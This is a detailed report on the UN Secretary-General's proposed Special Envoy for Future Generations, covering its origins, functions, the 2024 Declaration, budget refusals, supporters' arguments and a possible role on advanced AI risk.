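# The Proposed UN Special Envoy for Future Generations

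## What the Secretary-General proposed

The UN Special Envoy for Future Generations is a proposed post whose holder would speak for people not yet born, both within the UN and in talks between governments. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, put the idea forward in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his report on reforming international cooperation, and set out the envoy's functions in *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), better known as Policy Brief 1. Governments took note of the proposal in September 2024, neither approving nor rejecting it. As far as the public record shows, nobody holds the post. Tilbury (2026) reported in August, in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, that the appointment was still on hold.

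### How the UN appoints and pays an envoy

The UN's 193 member states each have one vote in the General Assembly, where they debate, pass resolutions and settle the organisation's budget. The Secretary-General is the UN's "chief administrative officer" and heads its permanent staff, the Secretariat. Chapter XV of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets out the rules for his office. The Assembly appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council, the smaller body responsible for peace and security. He appoints the staff under regulations set by the Assembly (Meron, 1982, *Charter Powers of the United Nations' Secretary-General with regard to the Secretariat*).

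A special envoy is a senior official whom the Secretary-General appoints to represent him on one subject. Many envoys work on a particular war or dispute, and others on a theme such as youth. He can appoint one without waiting for governments to vote. For example, the Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees, the More the Secretary-General Matters* (2026) recounts that Guterres appointed a personal envoy for Sudan in November 2023 and that the Security Council welcomed the appointment ten days later.

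The UN's regular budget, which member states must fund through assessed shares, can cover salaries, travel and an office for the envoy, but only if the General Assembly approves the spending. Otherwise the post would need extrabudgetary funding, which governments or foundations give voluntarily and which lasts only as long as they remain interested. A Secretary-General can create the post on his own authority but may still need governments to keep it going. Guterres has little time left to use that authority, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. When Heath (2026) surveyed the candidates in *Who will replace Guterres at the UN?* on 24 November, the UN had not chosen his successor.

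### The 2013 options

The idea predates Guterres. Before Rio+20, the UN's 2012 conference on sustainable development, youth groups and the Alliance for Future Generations campaigned for a UN high commissioner for future generations. The UN already had high commissioners for refugees and for human rights, each with a standing office. An early draft of the conference text mentioned a high commissioner or ombudsperson for future generations. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), a supporter of the idea, complained in *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2012) that the draft committed states only to consider the proposal further.

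Governments did not agree even to that, and their final text instead invited the Secretary-General to write a report on solidarity between generations. In *After Rio+20* (2012), the Intergenerational Foundation called the outcome a great disappointment for campaigners, but saw "a chink of light" in the invitation because a report would give them another chance to press for the office.

Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, delivered that report in 2013 as *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (A/68/322). It gave governments four options. The most ambitious was the high commissioner, whose office would do research and advise governments and UN agencies on request. A special envoy would have "less of an institutional footprint" and would be a single independent advocate who served a fixed term and reported to the General Assembly every year. Governments could instead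 make future generations a standing item on the agenda of the high-level political forum, the UN's main regular meeting on sustainable development. Or the Secretary-General could coordinate the work of UN agencies through the board on which their heads sit.

Campaigners did not much want an envoy. Bradford, a policy officer at the World Future Council, gave its view in *A Voice for Future Generations at the United Nations?* He argued that a mandate defined by member states through the General Assembly would carry more legitimacy than an appointment by the Secretary-General. He thought a high commissioner could manage with three to five staff and $2–3 million a year. He considered coordination between agencies the weakest of the four options, because it left the subject at the margins of the UN, with departments that already had too much to do. Ten years later, Guterres noted in an endnote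 to Policy Brief 1 that the other options "were not pursued"; only coordination between agencies had made progress.

### The envoy in Our Common Agenda

Guterres returned to the envoy in paragraph 58 of *Our Common Agenda*, writing, "I propose the appointment of a Special Envoy for Future Generations". Governments and campaigners had by then suggested a commissioner, an ombudsperson, a commission of "Global Guardians" and a new use for the UN's dormant Trusteeship Council. Guterres wanted the envoy to explore whether any of these would work. The envoy could also represent "those who are expected to be born over the coming century" and support the UN's own long-term planning.

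Three other ideas in the report belong with this one.

- *The Futures Lab* would bring together the UN's work on foresight, the structured study of possible futures as an aid to planning. It would assess the future impact of major policies and report regularly on large trends and catastrophic risks. The envoy was to steer its first steps.
- *A repurposed Trusteeship Council* would deliberate on behalf of later generations. The Council once supervised territories on their way to self-government, and it suspended its work in 1994, when the last of them became independent. Guterres invited states to turn it into a body that could also advise on managing global risks, and made exploring this with them one of the envoy's first tasks.
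- *A declaration on future generations* would spell out what the living owe to those who come after, building on one that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 1997.

### Five functions

By March 2023, Guterres had moved from "I propose" to "I intend to appoint" an envoy. On 9 March he issued Policy Brief 1, the first of eleven papers he planned to inform governments before two summits, including the Summit of the Future in 2024 (Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt, 2023). The brief lists five functions for the envoy in fairly general language.

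The envoy would represent the interests of future generations across the UN system and, "as appropriate", in negotiations between governments. For example, the envoy might speak at the high-level political forum during a discussion of nuclear waste storage and argue for people who will live near the waste in 2150.

As a separate function, the envoy would advise governments and UN bodies on particular policies, using research and published assessments to show how a measure under discussion is likely to affect later generations. Some groups in the UN's consultations wanted "generational tests" for decisions with long-lasting effects, such as those on education or technology. If a UN agency were planning a water programme for a fast-growing city, the envoy's staff could check the design against the city's projected population in the 2080s.

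Much of the envoy's job would be to connect people already doing similar work. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, and the Network of Institutions for Future Generations links several such bodies. The envoy would help them share lessons, for example by putting officials drafting a future generations law in touch with the Welsh commissioner's office.

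The envoy would also help individual governments "on request", acting as a point of contact for states that want to build long-term thinking into their policymaking and directing resources for training and staffing to them. For example, a finance ministry that wanted a foresight unit but had nobody to run it might ask the envoy to help find trainers and a donor.

The envoy's remaining function would be to encourage UN bodies to make better use of foresight and to understand future risks and opportunities, drawing on the Futures Lab and the Secretary-General's scientific advisers. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs had already worked on immersive experiences of possible futures, meant to remind the people it deals with of the consequences of their actions. An envoy could introduce similar exercises in other departments.

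### "Would not be operational"

Guterres prefaced the list by saying that the envoy "would not be operational but would perform advisory and advocacy functions". Unlike the UN refugee agency, which shelters people, or the World Food Programme, which delivers food, the envoy would not run its own programmes.

None of the five functions would give the envoy power to make decisions. The envoy could not veto or delay a resolution, open an investigation, demand documents from a government or rule on a complaint. The office would control no money beyond its own running costs, and "channelling" resources would mean directing money that others had agreed to give. Guterres left monitoring, early warning and review off the list and mentioned them in an endnote, among functions that others had suggested in the past. Supporters of a high commissioner conceded in the 2013 report that even that office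 would largely lack the powers of national institutions.

### The forum and the fate of the Trusteeship Council

Because the envoy could only advise, Guterres wanted the office to have a regular audience. He suggested an annual report to the General Assembly, to a new intergovernmental forum on future generations, or to both. He preferred that the forum be a commission, set up as a subsidiary body of the Assembly. It would take no binding decisions. Governments would meet there to discuss how to carry out the declaration, compare national experience, and debate the envoy's assessments of how current decisions affect future generations. Civil society and young people could also take part. A 2024 policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government described the envoy and the forum as tools "working in tandem" to help countries act on the declaration and learn from one another.

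In 2021 Guterres had hoped that the Trusteeship Council would be this forum. Several delegations expressed reservations when the General Assembly discussed the idea in February and March 2022, and a year later he wrote that it "did not find favour among Member States". He did not give their reasons. One practical difference is that the Charter fixes the Trusteeship Council's purpose, whereas the Assembly can create a subsidiary body by its own vote. Guterres also considered lighter arrangements, such as a recurring agenda item in an existing body, but warned that anything less than a standing forum risked further strong rhetoric without the practical means to act on it.

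He also suggested that governments use the declaration to endorse the envoy's appointment and invite the envoy to report regularly to the Assembly. He did not strictly need this clause, but it would have given the envoy some of the backing from member states that Bradford had found lacking in the 2013 version.

### Who future generations are, and what threatens them

Policy Brief 1 defines future generations as "all people who will come after us". This covers a longer period than the "coming century" used in 2021, and it excludes everyone now alive, including children. The envoy described in the 2013 report would have had a mandate that also covered young people to some degree. Guterres said the two groups should be separate because young people should not have to bear the burden of advocating for their descendants and deserve to take part in decisions in their own right.

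According to the brief, more than 10 billion people are projected to be born before 2100, most of them in countries that are now low- or middle-income. That is about 130 million births a year. This total is separate from the projected world population in 2100, which the brief gives as 10.4 billion. *Our Common Agenda* had put the number of births at 10.9 billion, mainly in Africa and Asia.

During the consultations, governments had asked how duties to future generations should be balanced against duties to the living. Guterres answered that there is "no trade-off between meeting the needs of the present" and taking account of the future, because today's large problems can be solved only by long-term measures. He pointed to the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that states can act with foresight, and argued that earlier action on climate change and pandemic preparedness would have brought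 the world much closer to its current development goals. On this view, spending on basic services in poorer countries helps both the people who live there now and the many who will be born there. The 2013 report was more cautious. It said the need to choose between competing interests "cannot simply be wished away", and critics have raised the same doubt.

In the brief, Guterres gave a long list of things that could permanently damage the welfare or survival of future generations, including "inadequate stewardship of emerging technologies", "poor management of extinction-level threats and catastrophic risks to humanity", climate change, pollution and inequality. He wanted the declaration to commit states to the continued existence of humanity. He also wanted the forum to promote "future-proofing", which he defined as improving institutions to make humanity's long-term survival more likely,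 in part by addressing extreme risks.

The envoy's functions refer only to "future risks, challenges and opportunities". Guterres made more specific proposals for catastrophic risk in *Our Common Agenda*: a global risk report every five years and an Emergency Platform, a procedure for bringing together governments, UN agencies and others once a large crisis has begun. The Futures Lab was to support the risk report, and the envoy was to help steer the Lab, so the envoy's link to catastrophic risk was mainly through analysis done by others.

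## What governments agreed to and what they did not fund

The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. The Declaration on Future Generations is one of the Pact's two annexes. Guterres had hoped governments would endorse the envoy's appointment in the Declaration, but in paragraph 32(a) they only "take note of" his proposal for an envoy to support the Declaration's implementation.

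### What "take note" means

In decision 55/488, of September 2001, the Assembly reiterated that "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. Delegations often settle on them when some want to support a proposal and others want to delete it. If governments had "welcomed" the envoy instead, Guterres could have cited their political support. If they had "requested" him to appoint one, he would have had an instruction and a much stronger case for money from the regular budget.

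Governments were firmer about reviewing their own progress. They decided to hold a high-level meeting on future generations during the Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General is to write a report for it. Tilbury counts the envoy and this meeting as the Declaration's two concrete deliverables, but governments committed only to the meeting. The meeting is much less than Guterres wanted in Policy Brief 1, where he asked for a standing forum and an annual report from the envoy.

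Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations on the Declaration as co-facilitators, the states that draft a text and look for wording everyone can accept. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (November 2024) describes the talks as a months-long contest over every sentence. The diplomats in charge of the summit texts also asked the Secretariat to indicate informally which paragraphs would need money, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the UN's Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions. The committee reviews spending requests before the Assembly decides on them.

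Unlike the high commissioner proposed before Rio+20, the envoy did at least survive into the final text.

### What else the Declaration contains

The Declaration sets out principles, then commitments, then actions. It defines future generations much as Policy Brief 1 does. The commitments cover most of the UN's work: peace, poverty and inequality, human rights, gender equality, the environment, health, education and population change.

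Governments commit to harnessing the benefits of new and emerging technologies and reducing the risks through effective, inclusive and fair governance, and to narrowing the digital divides within and between countries. The text does not limit any particular technology or create a body to assess one. The warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" is in the opening paragraphs of the Pact itself.

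The Declaration's actions are closer to what the envoy would have done. Governments undertake to use science, data and foresight in long-term planning, to prepare better for future global shocks, and to coordinate across ministries so that everyday policy takes account of long-term interests. An envoy could have helped states with all of this, and paragraph 32(a) links the proposed post to carrying out the Declaration.

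Neither the Pact nor the Declaration is legally binding. This came up in May 2025, when UN committees were considering the budget. A delegation on the Committee for Programme and Coordination, which reviews the UN's work plans, remarked that the Pact was non-binding but also asked whether it deserved more prominence in the organisation's priorities (United Nations, *Draft report*, 2025).

### "In the coming weeks"

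Guterres could appoint an envoy without an endorsement, and at first he seemed ready to do so. Tilbury recounts that on 7 October 2024, fifteen days after the Assembly adopted the Pact, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced at a sustainability conference in Hamburg that Guterres planned to name an envoy "in the coming weeks".

Campaigners believed him. The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, had included the envoy proposal in a new alliance's platform that March. Its *One big step closer to a UN special envoy on future generations* called the announcement a huge boost. A month after Hamburg, the Stimson Center article was already discussing who should get the job.

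No appointment followed. Guterres wanted the envoy to hold the rank of Under-Secretary-General, the level of many UN department heads, and to have a small staff, which required posts and money.

### No money in 2025

On 21 September 2024, the day before governments adopted the Pact, the Secretariat told them what it would cost. It said that ten paragraphs of the Pact, five of the Global Digital Compact and one of the Declaration would need resources. The paragraph in the Declaration was probably the one on the review meeting, since taking note of a proposal costs nothing.

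Guterres then requested $8,474,000 for 2025. The Advisory Committee's report divides this into $5,183,600 for the Pact and $3,290,400 for the Global Digital Compact, which together make up the whole request, so none of it was for the Declaration or its envoy. The Committee advised funding only the most urgent needs in 2025 for conflict prevention, the largest item, and considering the rest in the 2026 budget. Secretariat officials had told the Committee that they might need more money from 2026 onward and would request it in those years' budgets.

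The same report covers a request from the UN's political affairs department for 22 posts for mediation and conflict prevention, work that the Pact explicitly called for. The Committee recommended against at least twelve of them, usually because it thought existing staff could do the job. On a proposed post for youth participation in mediation, it pointed out that the UN already had a Youth Office with sixteen posts. The Committee was unlikely to treat a request for an envoy more favorably, since governments had only noted that proposal.

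### The request for 2026

The envoy's office first appears in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026*, dated 28 May 2025. Guterres asked for $1,062,800 for it, about 0.03% of the $3,714.9 million total.

Most of the money, $901,300, was for five posts: the envoy, a senior adviser, two lower-ranking professionals and an administrative assistant. Travel would cost $81,900, outside contracts $59,100, and running costs, supplies and equipment $20,500. Guterres asked for about half of Bradford's lowest estimate for a high commissioner with an office of similar size.

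Three of the five posts would move from extrabudgetary funding to the regular budget, and the other two would be new. The plan was to open the office in 2025 with voluntary contributions and have member states take over the cost in 2026.

The Secretariat listed its request for the envoy's office under "other changes", a budget category for changes that do not fit elsewhere, rather than under "new and expanded mandates", which covers work that follows from governments' resolutions and decisions. Under "new and expanded mandates", it repeatedly cited the Pact as the reason for more spending: an extra $341,000 for the technology office, $490,000 for the peacekeeping department and $1,074,900 for political affairs.

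This suggests that the Secretariat did not regard paragraph 32(a) as a mandate. The transfer of existing posts does not seem to explain the choice, because the same budget lists conversions of temporary human rights positions under new mandates. In his foreword, Guterres nevertheless presented the office as part of carrying out the Pact and its annexes. He could argue that the envoy would help governments keep their promises, but not that they had told him to create the post. A delegation looking for savings could therefore oppose the request without going back on anything it had agreed to.

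### Which committee refused the post

Public accounts are vague about who rejected the post. In October 2025, Adam Day reported in United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* that a "Member State–led budgetary committee" had rejected it in June. Tilbury uses nearly the same words. Two committees were reviewing parts of the 2026 budget at about that time: the Committee for Programme and Coordination, which examines plans, and the Advisory Committee, which examines money and posts.

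Guterres wrote in the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), his September report to the Assembly, that the Advisory Committee "did not concur" with creating an Under-Secretary-General post under extrabudgetary funding in 2025. The committee is only loosely "Member State–led", because the Assembly appoints its members as individuals, not as formal representatives of their governments.

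The Committee had turned down a post that voluntary contributions would have paid for. The Assembly's rules require the Committee's agreement before the Secretariat creates a senior post, even with voluntary money. This rule is meant to stop donors from adding senior UN posts without oversight by member states. It also limits what supporters can achieve by raising philanthropic money themselves, as SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* proposes.

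The refusal also undid the plan for 2026, because Guterres could not transfer posts to the regular budget when their office had never opened. According to Day, Guterres had reaffirmed the envoy as a priority at the Hamburg conference that same June.

Guterres did not give the Committee's reasons in his September report. He promised that before presenting any new proposal, he would review what the Declaration requires "in the light of the recommendations" the Committee had made. This promise and the Committee's response to the 2025 requests suggest but do not confirm that the Committee doubted whether the work needed a new office and such a senior head. The Committee may also have considered the UN's finances.

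### How UN80 changed the budget

The UN's finances were poor. Member states owed the regular budget $760 million at the end of 2024, and by the end of April 2025 the UN had collected only 50.5% of that year's assessments, the lowest share in seven years. The Secretariat restricted hiring and spending to avoid defaulting on its payments.

Guterres launched UN80 on 11 March 2025, the year of the UN's eightieth anniversary. The initiative involves finding savings in administration, reviewing the thousands of tasks that governments have given the UN, and considering changes to its structure. The May budget reflected little of this. Guterres later told the Fifth Committee, where all member states negotiate the budget, that his staff had prepared most of it before UN80 began (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Fifth Committee on the revised estimates*).

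The revised budget he published on 4 September came to $3,238.2 million, 15.1% less than the approved budget for 2025, with 18.8% fewer posts. It cut the envoy's office from $1,062,800 and five posts to nothing. Other small offices in the same part of the budget fared differently.

| Office | May request | September revision | Posts, May to September | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | $1,062,800 | $0 | 5 to 0 | 100% |
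| Youth Office | $3,959,600 | $3,385,200 | 16 to 16 | 14.5% |
| Digital and Emerging Technologies | $1,898,500 | $1,611,800 | 9 to 8 | 15.1% |
| Data Protection and Privacy | $854,200 | $811,400 | 3 to 3 | 5.0% |

The UN has given two explanations for why there is no envoy. In September 2025 Guterres attributed this to the Advisory Committee's refusal. On the UN web page that tracks paragraph 32(a), the Secretariat instead cites "ongoing reform efforts and the current financial situation". The first explanation fits the dates better, since the Committee refused the post about three months before the revised budget came out. The table also suggests that the need for savings alone would have led to a smaller office. Still, the financial crisis made it much harder for Guterres to request the post again.

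He still called the envoy "the most effective configuration" for helping states to implement the Declaration, but for 2026 he proposed that the UN's existing staff advise governments that asked for help.

In December 2025 the Advisory Committee recommended the reduced budget with minor adjustments, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025) explains. On 30 December the Assembly adopted a 2026 budget of about $3.45 billion without a vote, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations.

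### On hold

The UN set itself a deadline of 31 July 2025 to prepare terms of reference and a budget proposal for the envoy, and its tracker lists both as completed. A December 2025 copy of the tracker lists the appointment itself as "temporarily on hold, pending further decisions by Member States", including decisions on UN80. The post might not be permanent, since the tracker describes the envoy as a centre of leadership that the UN needs "at least until" concern for future generations has become part of its ordinary work.

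Tilbury found the status unchanged in August 2026. By then governments had made one of the decisions that might have affected the envoy. A working group led by Jamaica and New Zealand had studied how the UN creates and reviews mandates, and the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 31 March, but the appointment remained on hold.

Some of the envoy's work has gone ahead under other arrangements. Guterres's office is responsible for setting up a network of officials across UN agencies who are responsible for future generations, and it planned a first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends, an informal coalition of states that want the Declaration carried out. On 14 July 2026 the President of the Assembly held an informal meeting on progress with the whole Pact, and the meeting reaffirmed the 2028 review. The network of officials resembles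 the coordination between agencies that Bradford considered the weakest of the four options in 2013. It could probably proceed because it needs no new senior post.

The Fifth Committee now has the 2027 budget to consider. Tilbury mentions no new funding request for the envoy in her August survey. Guterres had said he would review the Committee's objections before making one.

The Secretary-General's term is nearly over. As of 4 December, the Security Council had yet to recommend a successor from among eight candidates, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, with eleven votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security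 Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

UN officials are preparing in case no successor to Guterres is ready to take over on 1 January. Their options include an acting chief or an extension of his term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). An extension would give him more time to appoint the envoy himself, though he would still need the Advisory Committee's agreement to create the post at the rank he wanted.

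## The case for an envoy

Supporters of the envoy argue mainly that future generations need representation. People not yet born will live with the results of decisions made now, but they cannot vote, lobby or protest. Policy Brief 1, the UN paper on the envoy's functions, quotes the 1987 World Commission on Environment and Development: "We act as we do because we can get away with it". Thomas Hale, a professor at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, wrote in a commentary on the UN's *Our Common Agenda* that future people lack even the "weapons of the weak" available to marginalised people today.

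Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, argues that short political cycles lead governments to respond to pressures that arrive before the next election or spending round, and to leave much of the burden of climate change and public debt to later generations. Hale adds that early action against a slow-moving harm is the most useful kind but also the hardest to justify, because the harm is still uncertain and few people have noticed it. Even unselfish officials can neglect future generations, because a diplomat's job may never require thinking about the year 2100.

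Supporters also argue that no one at the UN is responsible for representing future generations. By January 2023 the General Assembly had adopted at least 394 resolutions that mention future generations, yet Guterres wrote in Policy Brief 1 that the UN had "no dedicated mechanism" for taking those generations into account. The UN Futures Lab helps departments with foresight, but it does not argue on anyone's behalf. Supporters conclude that an envoy with no other job would raise long-term effects that everyone else leaves out.

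The first three steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion depends on whether an advocate changes decisions, and there is less evidence for that. Guterres claimed "ample evidence" and cited a 2021 study by Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, who found that people make more sustainable choices when they take the perspective of future generations. This lends the idea some support, but diplomats negotiate on instructions from their governments, and a speech by an envoy may not change those instructions.

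Supporters also want one person to be responsible for the subject. The School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation, held discussions with people working on the Declaration in many countries. According to SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, the lesson from every country involved was that lasting results need a clear point of coordination. Wales's current and first future generations commissioners both signed SOIF's open letter supporting the envoy in September 2025. They know this kind of work well, though they also have an interest in seeing it spread.

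### The Simon Institute and existential risk

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, supported the envoy because it was concerned about catastrophic risk. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) explained that they wanted to build concern for future generations into the incentives behind policy. They chose to work internationally because catastrophic risks cross borders. The institute later wrote a UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change.

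An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Such risks matter to the case for an envoy because people can recover from most disasters but not from extinction. A government that counts only its living citizens when deciding what to spend on prevention leaves out everyone who would be born if the catastrophe were avoided. Counting them makes it worth spending much more to prevent even an unlikely catastrophe. Some philosophers reject part of this reasoning because they do not think a person who never exists has lost anything. They can still accept that a catastrophe with survivors would harm the survivors' descendants.

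In *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1*, written for the institute in August 2023, Malou Estier treated preventing global shocks and existential catastrophes as part of protecting future generations, and linked both to sustainable development. She asked for a special envoy, a more ambitious Futures Lab and a declaration. Guterres had already proposed an envoy and a declaration and was building up the Lab, so she was supporting his plans. He had also cited the institute's work on "future-proofing" in an endnote to Policy Brief 1.

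Estier also contributed to two joint documents. In *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues (2023) asked ministers to support "a voice and a forum" and to define future generations separately from youth. They pointed out that older people and Indigenous groups, as well as the young, speak up for later generations. The second, a submission on the Pact coordinated by the Oxford-linked project Future of Climate Cooperation, was more detailed. The United Nations' *Compilation of Stakeholders' written inputs for the Declaration on Future Generations* lists the Oxford project as a contributor but not the institute.

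Some of these requests match the text that governments adopted in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), and others do not.

| Request | Source | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration | Estier | Adopted in September 2024 |
| A definition separate from youth | Hale and colleagues | "All those generations that do not yet exist" |
| Foresight across the UN | Future of Climate Cooperation | A commitment to build these skills |
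| A special envoy | Estier | Noted without endorsement |
| A more ambitious Futures Lab | Estier | No mention of the Lab |
| A forum | Hale and colleagues | One high-level meeting, due in the 2028–29 session |
| A report every five years | Future of Climate Cooperation | One report, for that meeting |
| National offices or advocates | Future of Climate Cooperation | Coordination across government, with no new offices |

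The matches do not show that the institute influenced the text. Fiji and the Netherlands had used almost the same definition of future generations in a 2022 paper for the negotiations, a year before the memo to ministers. Many other groups also wanted a declaration. Estier's central concern is missing from the Declaration, which contains neither "existential" nor "catastrophic", although both words appear in the Pact itself.

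The institute now works mainly on AI. It narrowed its focus in 2023 and calls its current work "frontier AI diplomacy", according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on Digital Watch, a site that tracks digital policy. It trains diplomats, demonstrates AI systems to them and has advised on the design of the UN's new AI bodies. The profile does not mention the envoy, and the institute is not among the organisations listed on SOIF's letter, but this does not mean that it has changed its mind about the post.

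### An envoy paired with a forum

Five months before the summit, Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024) set out a fuller design in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations*. Their envoy would promote the Declaration, bring together national institutions and work with the Futures Lab on reports about future risks, much as Guterres had proposed.

They also wanted the envoy to check on governments and the UN. The envoy would regularly publish a review of how the Declaration was being carried out, including the obstacles. With other UN bodies, the envoy would examine major UN decisions and report where those decisions served or neglected future generations. Guterres had left monitoring and review off his list. The envoy still could not overrule anyone, but governments would find a published criticism harder to ignore than a speech.

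The forum, much like the one Guterres proposed, would give the envoy a place to present these findings. Governments could also use it to develop joint recommendations to the General Assembly. It would leave decisions to specialised bodies, such as the World Health Organization on health, and focus on problems that span several fields or that no existing body covers.

Suppose the envoy found that most governments approve nuclear waste sites without estimating the costs after 2100. At the forum, a country that does make such estimates could explain its method, and others could report at the next meeting whether they had tried it. The envoy would not have to persuade governments one at a time, and the forum would have someone to gather evidence between meetings.

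Hale and colleagues were open to the options Guterres had considered for the forum. They also suggested starting with an informal group and formalizing it later, or expanding the high-level political forum, whose work on the UN's current development goals runs to 2030. So far governments have agreed only to the single review meeting, so appointing an envoy now would put half of the design in place, without the forum.

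Some supporters would accept a weak office at first. In *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, Wilson and Ware note that the UN's youth envoy began with very little authority, and that the Assembly created a stronger Youth Office in 2022. They hope the new envoy's office would grow in the same way, but concede that without resources and some authority it could become "a token gesture".

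### An envoy for UN80

By October 2025 the Advisory Committee had refused the post and the UN was cutting its budget. Adam Day of United Nations University argued that the cuts made the envoy more useful. He thought UN80 lacked a purpose beyond saving money, and that an envoy could start by asking what kind of organisation could best deal with the largest risks to humanity over several generations. Governments might then consider larger changes, such as making the environment a core part of the UN's work, before they discussed which posts to cut.

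Day also thought an envoy could help governments choose among the thousands of mandates they have given the UN. The envoy would apply the UN's Common Principles on Future Generations, which a committee of UN agencies adopted in 2023, and promote assessments of long-term costs. For example, an assessment could compare the money saved this year by cutting disaster response with the damage from later disasters. Day cited the Netherlands and Wales as places that already use such tests or planning tools.

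Day also suggested that the envoy could act as an ombudsperson for small states and young people, who had complained that UN officials were working on UN80 behind closed doors. The envoy could insist that officials consult them. This would broaden the envoy's role, since Guterres had deliberately distinguished future generations from young people alive today.

The argument about mandates is the most practical, because governments need a way to choose among them. However, governments can use the Common Principles without an envoy, and a five-person office could assess only a small share of the mandates. Day himself acknowledged that an envoy could not make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget process.

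Governments have since taken up part of his idea without creating the post. On 24 April 2026 the President of the General Assembly held a discussion on how the Pact could guide UN80, according to IISD's *Member States Explore Alignment Between UN80, Pact for the Future* (2026). The Assembly had adopted its resolution on mandates the month before, so an envoy appointed now would be too late to shape it.

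### What the envoy could do about advanced AI

Supporters often mention technology. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), which Hale wrote with Fin Moorhouse, Toby Ord and Anne-Marie Slaughter, lists the responsible development of emerging technology and the management of existential risks among four issues a declaration should cover. Wilson and Ware say that policymakers often overlook the risks of AI and biotechnology.

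Suppose the General Assembly is negotiating a resolution that asks states to require safety tests before companies release their most capable AI models. Some delegations want the tests to cover only familiar harms, such as fraud. Others want them to also check whether the models could help people make biological weapons and whether humans could lose control of AI systems.

As an advocate, the envoy could ask to speak and argue for the broader text, on the grounds that later generations could not undo some of these harms. The envoy's staff could also write a short assessment of how each version would affect people born after 2050. They would have to rely on published research, since they could not require a company to hand over its test results.

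The envoy could ask Finland's Committee for the Future and similar bodies how they have examined AI, and share their methods with other parliaments. If a small delegation with no AI specialist asked for help, the envoy could find it a trainer, perhaps from the Simon Institute. The envoy and the Futures Lab could run a "backcasting" exercise, in which participants choose a future they want, such as well-governed AI in 2050, and work backwards to the decisions needed to reach it. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025) recommends this method for AI policy.

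The envoy's influence would end when delegations settled the text. The envoy could not propose an amendment, vote or stop a powerful state from deleting the clause on loss of control. Even if the broader text passed, the Assembly could only recommend the tests. Governments would still have to pass laws, companies would have to comply, and the tests would have to detect the danger. The envoy could not inspect a laboratory or delay a model's release.

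An envoy might therefore make a catastrophe slightly less likely, but this would depend on several steps that other people control. Supporters can reply that the office would cost only about $1 million a year, so even a tiny reduction in the risk would be worth the money. That is fair if the envoy has some effect, but the same calculation would justify almost any inexpensive office concerned with extinction, so supporters still need evidence that this one would change what governments do.

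### Whether the UN's AI bodies already cover this

The need for an envoy is less obvious on AI, because the UN now has three bodies working on it. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full report is due in 2027. In the UN's announcement, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). His co-chair, Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to our species".

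The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries took part, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is an Under-Secretary-General and special envoy, the kind of position Guterres wanted for future generations.

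Supporters can answer that none of the three has a mandate centred on people not yet born. Governments set up the Dialogue partly to narrow digital divides and help AI contribute to the UN's current development goals, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The panel organises its findings under seven headings, including security, human rights and the economy, but none is specifically about future generations. Gill's comments on the panel's report were about displaced workers, inequality and communities that come to depend on systems built without them in mind.

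Yusuf and colleagues think short-term priorities such as economic competition too often shape AI policy. They propose an AI foresight network to complement the scientific panel, with contributions from both the technology envoy and an envoy for future generations.

This answers only part of the objection. Bengio and Ressa did not need a special mandate to warn about catastrophe, and a disaster that would kill people alive today already gives governments a reason to act. An envoy would add more where the interests of present and future people differ. For example, governments might hand important decisions to AI systems for the immediate benefits, even though later generations might be unable to reverse this. The panel can describe that risk, but its role is not to argue for the people who would inherit it. An envoy might also be more useful on a technology for which the UN has no panel or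 regular meeting, since there would be no obvious place to raise future generations' interests.

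## The case against an envoy and the record of similar offices

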